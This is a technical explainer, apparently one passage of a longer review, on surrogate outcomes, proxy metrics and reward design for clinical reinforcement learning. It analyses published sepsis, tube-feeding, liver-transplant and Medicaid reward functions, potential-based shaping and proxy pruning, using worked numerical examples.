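The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers, so only the other 28% could reveal a difference. Yang and colleagues compared the policies on the fifth of the data they had kept out of training. If discounts were spread evenly, that fifth included about 45 discounted subscribers on whom the policies disagreed. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses, but a loss of $24 would not be trivial compared with the $40 per subscriber that the index predicted its policy would gain over three years.

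As in the job training study, the early measurements were partly the outcome, because revenue in the first six months counts towards revenue over 18 months. A discount is also less likely than a drug to do harm that the early measurements miss.

### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Researchers can use past randomised experiments, rather than older records, to learn how early measurements relate to the outcome. This is the meta-analytic approach again, but online companies have enough experiments to compare and combine many proxies.

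Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

quality = r / √(1 + v/V)

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, v is the variance of the noise in the new experiment, and V is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Since v shrinks as an experiment grows, the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

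In a small medical trial, for example, early deaths might have r = 0.9 and v/V = 8, for a quality of 0.9/3 = 0.30. A blood marker with r = 0.6 and v/V = 0.44 would have a quality of 0.6/1.2 = 0.50, so it would be the better guide. In a trial 100 times larger, early deaths would be the better guide, with a quality of 0.87 compared with 0.60 for the marker. Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine proxies, using the weights that give the highest quality. Two proxies that carry nearly the same information do not both get a large weight.

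Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, studied a similar trade-off with 70 measures and over 300 experiments. They defined a measure's *sensitivity* as the share of past experiments in which it showed a statistically significant change, and its *directionality* as its agreement with the long-term effect. More sensitive measures tended to have lower directionality. The short-term version of the long-term goal had the highest directionality and the lowest sensitivity.

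Their method finds the *Pareto front*, the set of combined proxies that can't be improved on one property without getting worse on the other. Some of these proxies were eight times as sensitive as the goal and consistently moved in the same direction as it. Researchers still have to choose a proxy from the front, and in medicine that choice would depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Blood pressure would score very highly for sensitivity in vasopressor trials.

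Both methods assume that a new experiment resembles the past ones. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a proxy can fail when a team targets it. Activity after seven days might predict activity after sixty in past experiments, but stop predicting it once a team raises seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The correlation in the old data was real, but it came from other kinds of intervention.

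Chance can also create a false relationship between proxy and outcome. If one arm of a trial happens to receive healthier patients, both its early measurements and its survival will look better, even if the treatment does nothing. Across many small trials, this produces a correlation between the measured effects. One solution is to split each trial's patients in half at random, then estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other.

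A simple alternative is to use an early version of the outcome, such as 28-day mortality in place of one-year mortality. The workshop participants found this hard to improve on for their platforms. They mostly judged it by whether early and late results led to the same decision. In one set of 200 tests at Netflix, decisions at two weeks and two months would have agreed 95% of the time. But in Riverside, early employment was a poor guide to the size of the long-term effect, and in drug trials, some drugs that looked beneficial on early measures turned out to do serious harm.

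### Why the intervals can be too narrow

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a surrogate index can give falsely narrow confidence intervals. The index replaces each patient's actual outcome with a prediction, and predictions vary much less than outcomes. The usual interval accounts for chance variation in those predictions but not for possible bias in the index.

In the infection trial, directly comparing one-year survival among the 400 patients under 65 would give a 95% interval of about ±8 points. If the older dataset is very large, the index that uses only infection clearance gives an effect of 3 points with an interval of ±0.9. When the assumptions hold, some of this extra precision is real, because the index leaves out deaths unrelated to the infection.

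But suppose that half of the link between clearance and survival is due to frailty. The true effect is then 1.5 points, while the reported interval still runs from 2.1 to 3.9. Enrolling more patients would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The interval is even more misleading when clearance predicts survival poorly. If patients with clearance in the older records had a survival rate only one point higher than those without it, the interval would shrink to ±0.09, even though the index would contain almost no information about survival.

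This bias matters in practice. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from non-randomised data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They prefer to learn proxies from experiments when there are enough of them. Two organisations at the workshop reported that indices built from ordinary user data agreed well with long-term results, but many companies have too few long experiments to detect when such an index fails.

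### What medicine would need

The main obstacle is a shortage of comparable trials. Large online platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, but according to Sigerson and colleagues, many still have too few long ones to learn an index from experiments alone. An index with five components needs at least five long-term experiments, and usually many more for a precise estimate. In medicine, those trials would have to test similar treatments in similar patients and measure the same five markers at the same times, as well as the long-term outcome. About a dozen small trials have studied the hypotension prediction index, and only one of them was designed to measure patient outcomes.

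Existing trials are also a selected group. Teams that run online experiments usually stop them early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments tend to have modest effects. Similarly, in medicine, a drug that fails to improve early measurements in small trials is unlikely to reach a large one. Researchers therefore have little evidence about treatments that worsen a marker but improve survival.

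Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched known long-term results. A medical version could start in areas with many similar trials, where researchers share individual patient data and link participants to death registries. Researchers could fit an index on all but one trial, predict the result of the omitted trial, and compare the prediction with the actual result. Repeating this for every trial would show how large the errors usually are, which is more informative than the index's own confidence interval.

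Even a successful library of average effects would not validate a treatment rule. Researchers would also need long-term outcomes for patients whose treatment under the rule would differ from usual care. Suppose treatment would differ for 28% of patients, as it did between the two newspaper policies, and that following the rule would lower mortality in this group from 10% to 9%. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial would need about 13,500 of these patients per arm, and researchers would have to assess about 96,000 patients to find all 27,000.

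The length of treatment also matters. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate methods were designed for the long-term effects of short-term treatments. A week of antibiotics is over before a six-week measurement, but a daily blood pressure drug continues to act for years afterwards and may cause harm that no early measurement could reflect. A surrogate index also covers only one treatment decision. In intensive care, clinicians adjust treatment every few hours, and each adjustment changes the measurements that guide the next one.

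## How are vital signs and severity scores turned into a reward?

Because treatment in intensive care changes every few hours, developers often want a score for each step. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers using sepsis records from the same Boston hospital published three ways to calculate one. Matthieu Komorowski co-wrote all three papers.

### Three sepsis rewards

The simplest reward, which Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, is +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days, −100 if the patient has died, and 0 at every earlier step. The number 100 is arbitrary, because with nothing else in the reward, ±15 would lead to the same policy. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, used ±15 for survival or death in hospital. The size of the final reward starts to matter when developers add rewards at earlier steps.

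Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards for changes in the SOFA score and in lactate:

r = C₀ × 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁(SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

A prime marks the value four hours later. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of a very large change in lactate. The constants are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. At the end, the policy receives +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and wanted the intermediate rewards to be small enough not to outweigh the reward for survival.

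With these constants, if lactate is in the usual millimoles per litre, a fall of 1 adds 1.52 to the reward, about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half of the whole scale. The reward subtracts 0.025 for each step in which the SOFA score stays the same, whether that score is 3 or 20, although the paper says that the reward should penalise high scores. The tanh function also limits the penalty for a sudden rise in lactate, so a policy can gain reward when lactate rises quickly and falls slowly. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the policy loses 2.00. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the policy gains 6.09. Lactate is then back where it began, but the policy has a net gain of about 4 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival.

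The third design replaces hand-picked measurements with a predicted risk of death. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to estimate p, the probability of death given the patient's current observations. They then rewarded any fall in the log-odds of death:

r = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p′ / (1 − p′)]

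The reward is based on log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. Across more than 186,000 steps in the records, the rewards ran from −3 to 3. There is no separate reward for survival.

### The same patient under each reward

Consider an invented patient in her last twelve hours in intensive care. She leaves the unit alive but dies at home on day 60.

| | SOFA | Lactate | Predicted risk | AI Clinician | SOFA and lactate | Log-odds |
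|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 3.0 | 20% | | | |
| After starting a vasopressor | 9 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 | +1.27 | −0.29 |
| After giving fluid | 8 | 2.3 | 15% | 0 | −0.46 | +0.64 |
| After stopping the vasopressor | 5 | 2.1 | 10% | 0 | +0.77 | +0.46 |
| Final reward | | | | −100 | +15 | none |

For the vasopressor, the SOFA and lactate reward is −0.125 × 2 − 2 × tanh(−1.0) = −0.25 + 1.52 = +1.27. The log-odds reward is ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29.

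The SOFA and lactate design gave starting the vasopressor the highest immediate reward of the three actions and giving the fluid the lowest. The log-odds design ranked them in the opposite order. The AI Clinician's reward does not distinguish between the actions. They are worth about −98, −99 and −100 only because of the discount factor of 0.99, and only a comparison with many other patients could show whether one of them was a mistake. The final rewards have opposite signs because one design counts deaths up to 90 days and the other stops counting when the patient leaves intensive care.

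Changing the weights can reverse the result even when the measurements stay the same. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also combines SOFA with lactate, but subtracts 0.1 per step for each point of the current SOFA score and 1 for each point of increase. It keeps the lactate weight at 2 and gives a final reward of ±25. Under these weights, the three actions earn −1.18, −0.48 and +2.59, so starting the vasopressor is now the worst action and stopping it is the best.

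Much of that swing comes from the cardiovascular part of SOFA. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this part depends on the vasopressor dose. In the original SOFA, a mean pressure below 70 mmHg without vasopressors adds 1 point, and a low dose of noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor, adds 3. Starting the drug therefore raised this patient's score by 2 even if nothing else about her changed. Stopping it lowered her score by 3. If her pressure had dropped below 70 again, the score would still have fallen by 2, and the policy would have earned a reward for stopping the drug too early. So a reward for SOFA can encourage too little vasopressor, the opposite of the error that a reward for blood pressure encourages.

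The original system may have had a related problem. Raghu and colleagues' policy treated the sickest patients less aggressively than clinicians did, which they attributed to the small number of such patients. Riachi and colleagues report that Gottesman's group explained this differently. Clinicians had treated nearly all very sick patients aggressively, and those patients earned low rewards because they were so ill, so the records could not show that withholding treatment would have been worse. Both explanations may be right, and giving SOFA more weight would not fix either problem.

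### What the log-odds reward adds up to

Write L for the log-odds of death. Without discounting, the total over three steps is

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

The intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last. For the invented patient, the total is −0.29 + 0.64 + 0.46 = 0.81, the same as ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90). The policy cannot change the first observation, so it can raise the total only by making the patient look low-risk at the last one. It would receive the same total for a patient who spent two days close to death as for one who recovered smoothly, if both began and ended with the same predicted risk. It would also receive as much for a patient who died suddenly after a reassuring set of observations as for a survivor.

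Peng and colleagues describe their objective as the accumulation of low mortality risk rather than mortality itself, but the algebra does not quite support this. With their discount factor of 0.99, each intermediate log-odds value keeps a weight of at most 1%, so the total still depends mainly on the first and last values. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* comes closer to accumulated risk because it uses the log-odds itself as the penalty at every step. However, when the predicted risk is above 50%, the log-odds are positive and each additional step adds to the penalty, so a patient who dies quickly can receive a smaller total penalty than one who survives after a long critical illness.

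Even with a perfect risk model, maximising the log-odds reward is not the same as maximising survival. Lowering a patient's risk of death from 2% to 1% gives a reward of 0.70, and lowering it from 50% to 33% gives 0.69, although the first change saves one patient in 100 and the second saves 17. The reward can also favour a treatment that leads to more deaths. Suppose treatment A leaves every patient with a 20% risk, while treatment B leaves half of them at 1% and half at 60%. B has the higher average risk, at 30.5%, but its average log-odds are −2.09, compared with −1.39 for A. Because the reward favours lower log-odds, a policy trained on it would choose B.

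### Clinicians' treatment is part of the predicted risk

A risk model trained on hospital records estimates how likely patients were to die given the care they went on to receive. Suppose 100 patients have dangerously low blood pressure, clinicians give nearly all of them vasopressors, and 15 die. The model learns to associate this pressure with a 15% risk of death. If a new policy withheld the drug and 60 of 100 such patients died, the model would still predict a 15% risk from their initial low pressure.

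Later observations would partly correct this error, because untreated patients would get visibly worse and their predicted risk would rise. But the total reward depends almost entirely on the last observation, which has no later observation to correct it. A low predicted risk at that point assumes that clinicians will continue to care for the patient as they did in the records.

The error can also go the other way. Clinicians give vasopressors to their sickest patients, so high doses are associated with death in the records. If the dose is one of the model's inputs, starting the drug can raise the predicted risk even in a patient whom it helps. This could explain the −0.29 in the table. Peng and colleagues included the vasopressor dose in their observations, but their deep-learning policy does not seem to have avoided the drug. It recommended the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor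 3.8 times as often as clinicians did. Peng and colleagues suspect faults in the neural network's value estimates, and their results cannot show how much the reward contributed.

The risk model was correct for 73.1% of test observations. This figure is hard to interpret because 88% of the patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival could have scored higher. Peng and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, which makes it better at identifying patients in danger but inflates every predicted risk. Ideally, the inflation adds the same constant to all the log-odds and cancels out when the reward subtracts one log-odds value from another.

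### Rewards in use in 2025 and 2026

Sepsis researchers still use organ failure scores. The 2026 benchmark and *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) both build their sepsis rewards from a smoothed version of SOFA. The latter also penalizes vasopressor use and puts a safety limit on lactate instead of including it in the reward. The limit prevents a policy from making up for dangerous lactate by improving something else, which the 2017 formula allowed.

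Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, applied the same general design to tube feeding. Their system chooses calories, protein and water every four hours, and they trained it on 11,378 intensive care patients. It earns intermediate rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium within target ranges. For each marker, u is the distance from the middle of the range, divided by half the range's width. The reward is

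1 − |u| inside the range, and 1 − (u² + 1)/2 outside it.

The glucose range is 100 to 180 mg/dL. The reward is 1 at 140, 0 at either limit, and −2.6 at 240. It is also −2.6 at 40 because the formula is symmetrical, although clinicians would regard 40 as an emergency and 240 as much less urgent. In NICE-SUGAR, the group with more episodes of very low glucose also had more deaths.

*DeepEN* gives a final reward of +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not, values that Tan and colleagues took from earlier studies. They weighted the three markers equally because they had no strong evidence for favoring one, and chose the overall size of the intermediate rewards by testing six settings. They acknowledge that the reward is handcrafted. The timing is better thought out than in the sepsis designs because *DeepEN* averages each marker over a period that suits it, from 4 hours for glucose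 to as much as 24 hours for sodium.

In liver transplantation, the decision is whether to accept a particular donor liver. Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, used records of 43,595 candidates. Each time a candidate had a new MELD score, a measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests, the policy could wait, transplant or remove the candidate from the list. The reward for waiting is

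(MELD − MELD′) × min(MELD′, 24)/24

plus 1 if the available liver later failed in another patient, or 0.25 if it was later discarded. A successful transplant earns 1 and a graft failure within a year costs 4, with death of the recipient counted as graft failure. Removing a candidate earns 1 if the candidate had recovered and costs 1 if the candidate died or became too sick for a transplant.

Melehy and colleagues set the penalty for graft failure high because a failed graft also uses up a liver that could have saved someone else. If p is the probability of failure, a transplant has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p. For a candidate who would otherwise certainly die, not transplanting has a reward of −1, so the policy chooses a transplant only when p is below 40%. It would reject a liver that gave this candidate a 55% chance of success. That may be right if another candidate would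 benefit more, but the policy would make the same choice even if nobody else could use the liver.

They selected the weights with a grid search over 48 combinations. The search included penalties of 2, 4 and 8 for graft failure, which put the threshold for this candidate at 67%, 40% and 22%. A search can find the penalty that gives the best results on chosen measures, but choosing between these thresholds means deciding how to share scarce organs. The reward for waiting also needs scrutiny, because the policy loses 5 points if a candidate's MELD score rises from 20 to 25. That is more than it loses for a failed graft and five times what it loses for removing a candidate who then dies.

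*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach outside the hospital. The team used records of 3,175 members of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to train a policy that chooses among nine actions, including housing assistance, support for substance use and watchful waiting. The reward function penalises an emergency visit or hospital admission and rewards a fall in the patient's calculated risk score. It also gives a bonus for avoiding an acute event, scaled by the patient's earlier risk, and another for choosing an intervention that matches the patient's main area of risk.

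The matching bonus rewards the policy for choosing what its designers think a patient needs, whether or not the intervention helps. The policy recommended substance use support in 26% of cases, compared with under 0.1% in usual practice, and mental health support in 4%, compared with 34%. The team attributes these differences to patterns the algorithm learned. The bonus may also have contributed, but the article doesn't give the numerical weights needed to judge its influence, although the team has published its code. All the authors work for Waymark, a care management company.

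The Medicaid system also blocks unsuitable interventions outright. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends against using a large penalty instead, because an algorithm will still select an unsuitable intervention whenever the other rewards outweigh the penalty.

### Who checks the weights?

Developers have mostly set these weights by convention or trial and error. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) took the three sepsis constants and the ±15 from the 2017 paper, and *DeepEN* used the same ±15 for a different treatment. Melehy and colleagues say that designing a reward often requires trial and error. Riachi and colleagues say that neither the SOFA and lactate reward nor the log-odds reward uses potential-based shaping, a form that would guarantee the same best policy as a reward for survival alone.

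Some researchers have tried to choose rewards more systematically. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, search for rewards whose policies perform reasonably close to past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from the records. This screens out reckless policies, but a reward can pass both tests and still give a SOFA point the wrong weight. Xu and colleagues note that no guidelines exist for designing clinical rewards, and use a language model to help construct the rewards. This saves manual work, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give one organ, or one patient, relative to another.

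*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that every study should include sensitivity to the reward as a main analysis. If small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and have no basis for calling one policy the best. By that standard, the SOFA and lactate design needs much more testing, since starting a vasopressor was this patient's best treatment under one published set of weights and her worst under another.

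Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), call reward engineering the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and to receive credit for them as contributions in their own right. Publication would at least let clinicians work out what a set of weights implies and object to it. Few intensive care doctors would agree that a one-unit fall in lactate should count as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, but someone has to calculate that trade-off from the weights before doctors can judge it.

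## Can proxies guide learning while survival stays the goal?

Some developers distrust hand-picked reward weights but cannot learn enough from survival alone. They want proxies to speed up learning while survival still determines which policy is best. In theory, potential-based shaping achieves this exactly. Other methods give up part of the guarantee that survival determines the best policy in order to get more help from the proxies.

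### Bonuses that cancel out

In *potential-based shaping*, every patient state s has a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher when the patient looks better. After each step, the algorithm receives its usual reward plus a bonus:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Over a stay of three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

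Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. A stay of T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the end of every stay has a potential of zero, whether the patient went home or died, then

total with bonuses = total survival reward − Φ(s₀)

The patient's condition at the start determines Φ(s₀) before the policy chooses any treatment, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy for survival is still the best with the bonuses. This also holds from any later state s. If Q(s, a) is the value of treatment a when only survival counts, its value with the bonuses is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so every treatment available in that state loses the same amount. Xu and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved it in 1999.

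The bonus gives the algorithm earlier feedback. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a state with a 70% chance of survival is worth 40 and a state with an 80% chance is worth 60. If Φ estimates these values well, the algorithm receives about +20 as soon as a patient moves from the first state to the second. Without the bonus, it has to propagate the final reward back from the end of the stay to learn that the move was good.

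The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an algorithm with limited records may not find. A misleading potential can steer it towards a bad treatment early on, and the data may contain too few outcomes to correct the mistake. Shaping also adds no evidence about which treatment saves lives. The true difference in value between two treatments is the same with and without the bonuses.

### The score left over at the end

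A reward for changes in SOFA looks like potential-based shaping but usually lacks the final step. Suppose the potential is −0.125 times the SOFA score, which matches the weight in Raghu and colleagues' sepsis reward. For the invented patient in the previous section, the bonuses without discounting are:

| | SOFA | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | |
| After starting a vasopressor | 9 | −0.250 |
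| After giving fluid | 8 | +0.125 |
| After stopping the vasopressor | 5 | +0.375 |
| End of stay, potential set to 0 | | +0.625 |
| Total | | +0.875 |

The total is 0.125 × 7, which depends only on her first score. If she had deteriorated to a score of 15 instead, the earlier bonuses would have added up to −1.000 and the closing bonus would have been +1.875, for the same total of +0.875. The closing bonus is larger for the sicker patient only because it returns the points she lost on the way.

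Without the closing bonus, the last SOFA score stays in the total and competes with survival. Consider two treatments for patients who start at a score of 7, with a final reward of ±15 for survival or death:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90% | 89% |
| Average last SOFA score | 8 | 4 |
| Expected survival reward | 12.000 | 11.700 |
| SOFA rewards | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Total without the closing bonus | 11.875 | 12.075 |
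| Total with the closing bonus | 12.875 | 12.575 |

Without the closing bonus, the policy chooses treatment B, and one more patient in every hundred dies. B might have lower SOFA scores only because it uses less vasopressor. At these weights, one percentage point of survival is worth 0.30, so the policy would choose a treatment that causes one extra death per hundred patients if it lowered the average last SOFA score by more than 2.4 points.

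Adding the closing bonus would not fully fix the 2017 sepsis reward. Its SOFA term is the plain change in the score, but the theorem requires multiplying the next potential by γ. With γ at 0.99, this leaves each intermediate score with a weight of up to 1%. The lactate term is a larger problem because the formula applies tanh to the change in lactate, so a rapid rise followed by a slow fall can yield a net positive reward. A potential may use any function of the lactate level itself, including tanh, because a patient who returns to the same level also returns to the same potential.

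### Keeping the proxies small

Many developers leave the proxies in the total and try to keep them smaller than the reward for survival. Tan and colleagues did this systematically in DeepEN, their tube-feeding system. They added up each patient's intermediate rewards, found the median size of these totals, ignoring the sign, and multiplied all the intermediate rewards by

scale = λ × 15 / median total

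where 15 is the reward for survival. They chose λ = 0.2, so the median patient's intermediate rewards add up to 3 points in one direction or the other. Of the six values they tried, from 0 to 0.5, this one gave the largest estimated reduction in mortality. Larger values increasingly shifted the policy away from survival.

Scaling by the median doesn't cap any one patient's total. Half the patients have totals larger than 3, and some totals may be much larger, because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation once a marker is outside its range. A patient whose markers stay in range also earns points at every step, so a long stay can earn more than a short one.

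The comparison between 3 and 15 also makes survival look safer than it is, because it ignores how much a treatment changes each part of the reward. One percentage point of survival is again worth 0.30, so a feeding plan that raises a patient's intermediate total by 1 can score higher even if it lowers survival by three percentage points. Few feeding decisions are likely to change survival that much, but a change in calories could easily move glucose in or out of its range.

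Even a strict cap would give only a weak guarantee. If every patient's intermediate total had to lie between −3 and +3, two policies could differ by up to 6 points, equivalent to 20 percentage points of survival. To limit the possible loss to one percentage point of survival, developers would have to keep the totals within ±0.15, which is 1% of the reward for survival. The proxies would then give the algorithm much less guidance.

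Tan and colleagues estimate from past records that 18.8% of patients would die in hospital under DeepEN, compared with 22.8% under the clinicians' treatment. They derived these figures by comparing mortality among clinicians' patients with different predicted rewards and matching it to the policy's estimated value. But patients with high predicted rewards may have been less ill, so the estimate cannot establish that the scaling protected survival.

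### Using proxies only to rule treatments out

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, avoid adding proxies to the final reward. They use them to remove unpromising treatments and then let survival decide among the rest. Their reasoning is that a measurement may be too noisy to identify the best treatment but still good enough to identify bad ones. For sepsis, the method works as follows:

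1. Learn a separate value for each reward. The main reward is ±100 for survival or death at 90 days. The four proxies are the fall in SOFA over one four-hour step, the fall over two steps, and the same two changes for lactate. Every treatment in every patient state then has five values.
2. Draw a random weighting, consisting of five weights that add up to 1, and combine the five values into one score for each treatment. Then draw a treatment with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A larger β makes the highest-scoring treatment more likely.
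3. Repeat the second step at least 75 times, which is three times the number of possible treatments. Keep every treatment that came up at least once and remove the others.
4. Train a new policy on survival alone, allowing it to choose only among the treatments that remain.

The first step is difficult because the value of a treatment now depends on the treatments that follow, and which of those is best depends on the weighting. Training a separate model for every weighting would take a lot of computation, so Shirali and colleagues learn the five values together. They choose later treatments under a sampled weighting, favouring weightings under which the present treatment would be a likely choice. This tends to underestimate values, which is usually safer than overestimating them.

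Invented values for four treatments, with only two proxies, show what the method keeps and what it can lose:

| Treatment | Value for survival | Value for SOFA | Value for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Under any weighting, either A or B scores higher than C, so removing C is safe if the values are correct. Treatment D is best for survival, but it scores highest only when survival receives more than 75% of the weight. In simulations, Shirali and colleagues drew weightings from a distribution in which each proxy's average weight is ten times that of survival. With two proxies, the chance of drawing a survival weight above 75% would be less than one in a trillion. Strict pruning would almost certainly remove D before survival training began, and no amount of survival data could then bring it back.

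Pruning is therefore reliable only if each good treatment scores well on at least one proxy, or if survival has enough weight in the first stage. This is a weaker requirement than choosing the correct weights, but SOFA and lactate could both fail it. A vasopressor raises SOFA directly, and some vasopressors can also raise lactate without harming the patient.

### Tests of pruning

Shirali and colleagues first tried the method in a simulator of sepsis, where an algorithm could give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. Discharge earned +100 and death −100. To imitate incomplete records, they hid the final reward in 90% of cases. Ordinary Q-learning could match pruning with the right weights on the intermediate rewards, but it was very sensitive to those weights. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced its return from 2 to −8, worse than training on the sparse final reward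 alone. Results with pruning stayed stable across the weights they tried.

This is good evidence that a wrong weight can do more harm than leaving the proxies out, at least in this simulator. It is less informative about bad proxies. In a separate test based on a spacecraft-landing game, Shirali and colleagues added random noise to the intermediate rewards, and pruning still helped until the noise almost completely hid the signal. But random errors tend to average out over many steps, and the rise in SOFA after starting a vasopressor would not, because it goes in the same direction every time.

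They then used the records of 20,912 intensive care stays, including 4,917 in which the patient died within 90 days. They estimated returns with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. The clinicians' return was 51.9.

| Pruning | Treatments kept, out of 25 | How often the clinicians' choice was kept | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
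| Light (β = 20) | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate (β = 40) | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict (β = 160) | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

A return of 51.9 corresponds to about 24% mortality and a return of 66 to 17%, which would be a very large improvement. However, the 14-point difference is smaller than the standard error of 19. That standard error reflects variation across ten random seeds, which set the algorithm's random choices, and excludes the uncertainty from the limited number of patients. Light and moderate pruning both scored below the clinicians.

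The best method without pruning that Shirali and colleagues tested had a return of 51 ± 22, so the records do not clearly show an advantage for pruning either. They also measured how well each model's values separated patients who lived from patients who died. With strict pruning, mortality was 24.2 percentage points higher in the lowest quarter of values than in the highest. The difference was 24.6 points with a standard method, so this measure did not detect any improvement in the policy from pruning.

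The strictest setting removed the clinicians' choice about half the time. Keeping four treatments at random would have removed it about 84% of the time, so the proxies did identify treatments that clinicians tend to use. Clinicians can be wrong, and a policy that kept all their choices might have little room to improve. But they also see things that the records leave out, so a policy that cannot consider their choice in about half of all decisions needs stronger support than this estimate.

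Moderate pruning mostly removed extreme doses and combinations such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. Shirali and colleagues call such combinations incoherent. Many probably are, but a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid may need that treatment.

### Taking survival out of the reward

Xu and colleagues' medR keeps survival out of the reward and uses it only to help choose among rewards made from proxies. They object that survival is noisy, and that learning from a later death introduces hindsight bias because a training signal should depend only on what was known when the clinician made the decision. The second objection is weak because every reward comes after the decision, including a change in blood pressure an hour later. Hindsight would be a problem if the policy used future information to choose a treatment, but a policy trained on survival does not have to.

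A language model first picks seven measurements from a statistical summary of the records, and the researchers check the selection with clinicians. It then writes 20 candidate rewards as computer code, each with the form

reward = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λ × treatment cost

Here Φ is higher when the patient's measurements are closer to healthy values, and t is the time since the start of the record. Older measurements count for less. In the paper's sample sepsis reward, a 12-hour-old measurement has about 14% of the weight of a new one. Φ also shrinks as time passes, which is meant to stop a policy from keeping a patient stable without improving their condition.

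The first two terms are the shaping bonus, but medR has no survival reward to add it to. The final potential, which ordinary shaping has to cancel, therefore becomes the goal. If the final potential were zero, only the treatment cost would remain, and the best policy would be to treat nobody.

The sample reward shows how much depends on details of the code. Its potential cannot exceed 1, and each hour at the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25 from the reward. Four hours at that dose therefore roughly cancel out the reward for the largest possible improvement in the patient's condition.

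The decay over time can even favour an early death. Suppose two patients start with a potential of 0.4. One dies after 10 hours while her measurements still give a health score of 0.4, and the other recovers to 0.9 after 72 hours. In the sample code, the potential halves every 48 hours, and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour. Leaving out treatment costs, their totals are

early death: 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5^(10/48) × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.09

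recovery: 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48) × 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.25

The patient who died receives the higher total, and three days of treatment penalties for the survivor would widen the gap. A separate penalty for death would fix this, but medR omits one by design.

The researchers use survival to help select a reward, which is supposed to catch such errors. They rank the candidates on three measures, one of which is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score that combines survival with stable SOFA. For sepsis, this correlation was 0.68, so cases like the two above are probably not typical of the records. But a policy that maximises the reward could make them more common. The correlation also compares different patients, some of whom may have both good measurements and good survival because they were healthier from the start. And the researchers select from only 20 candidates, so selection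 cannot remove a fault that all of them share.

Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and kidney replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. The estimated policy values were:

| Reward used for training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate measures only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
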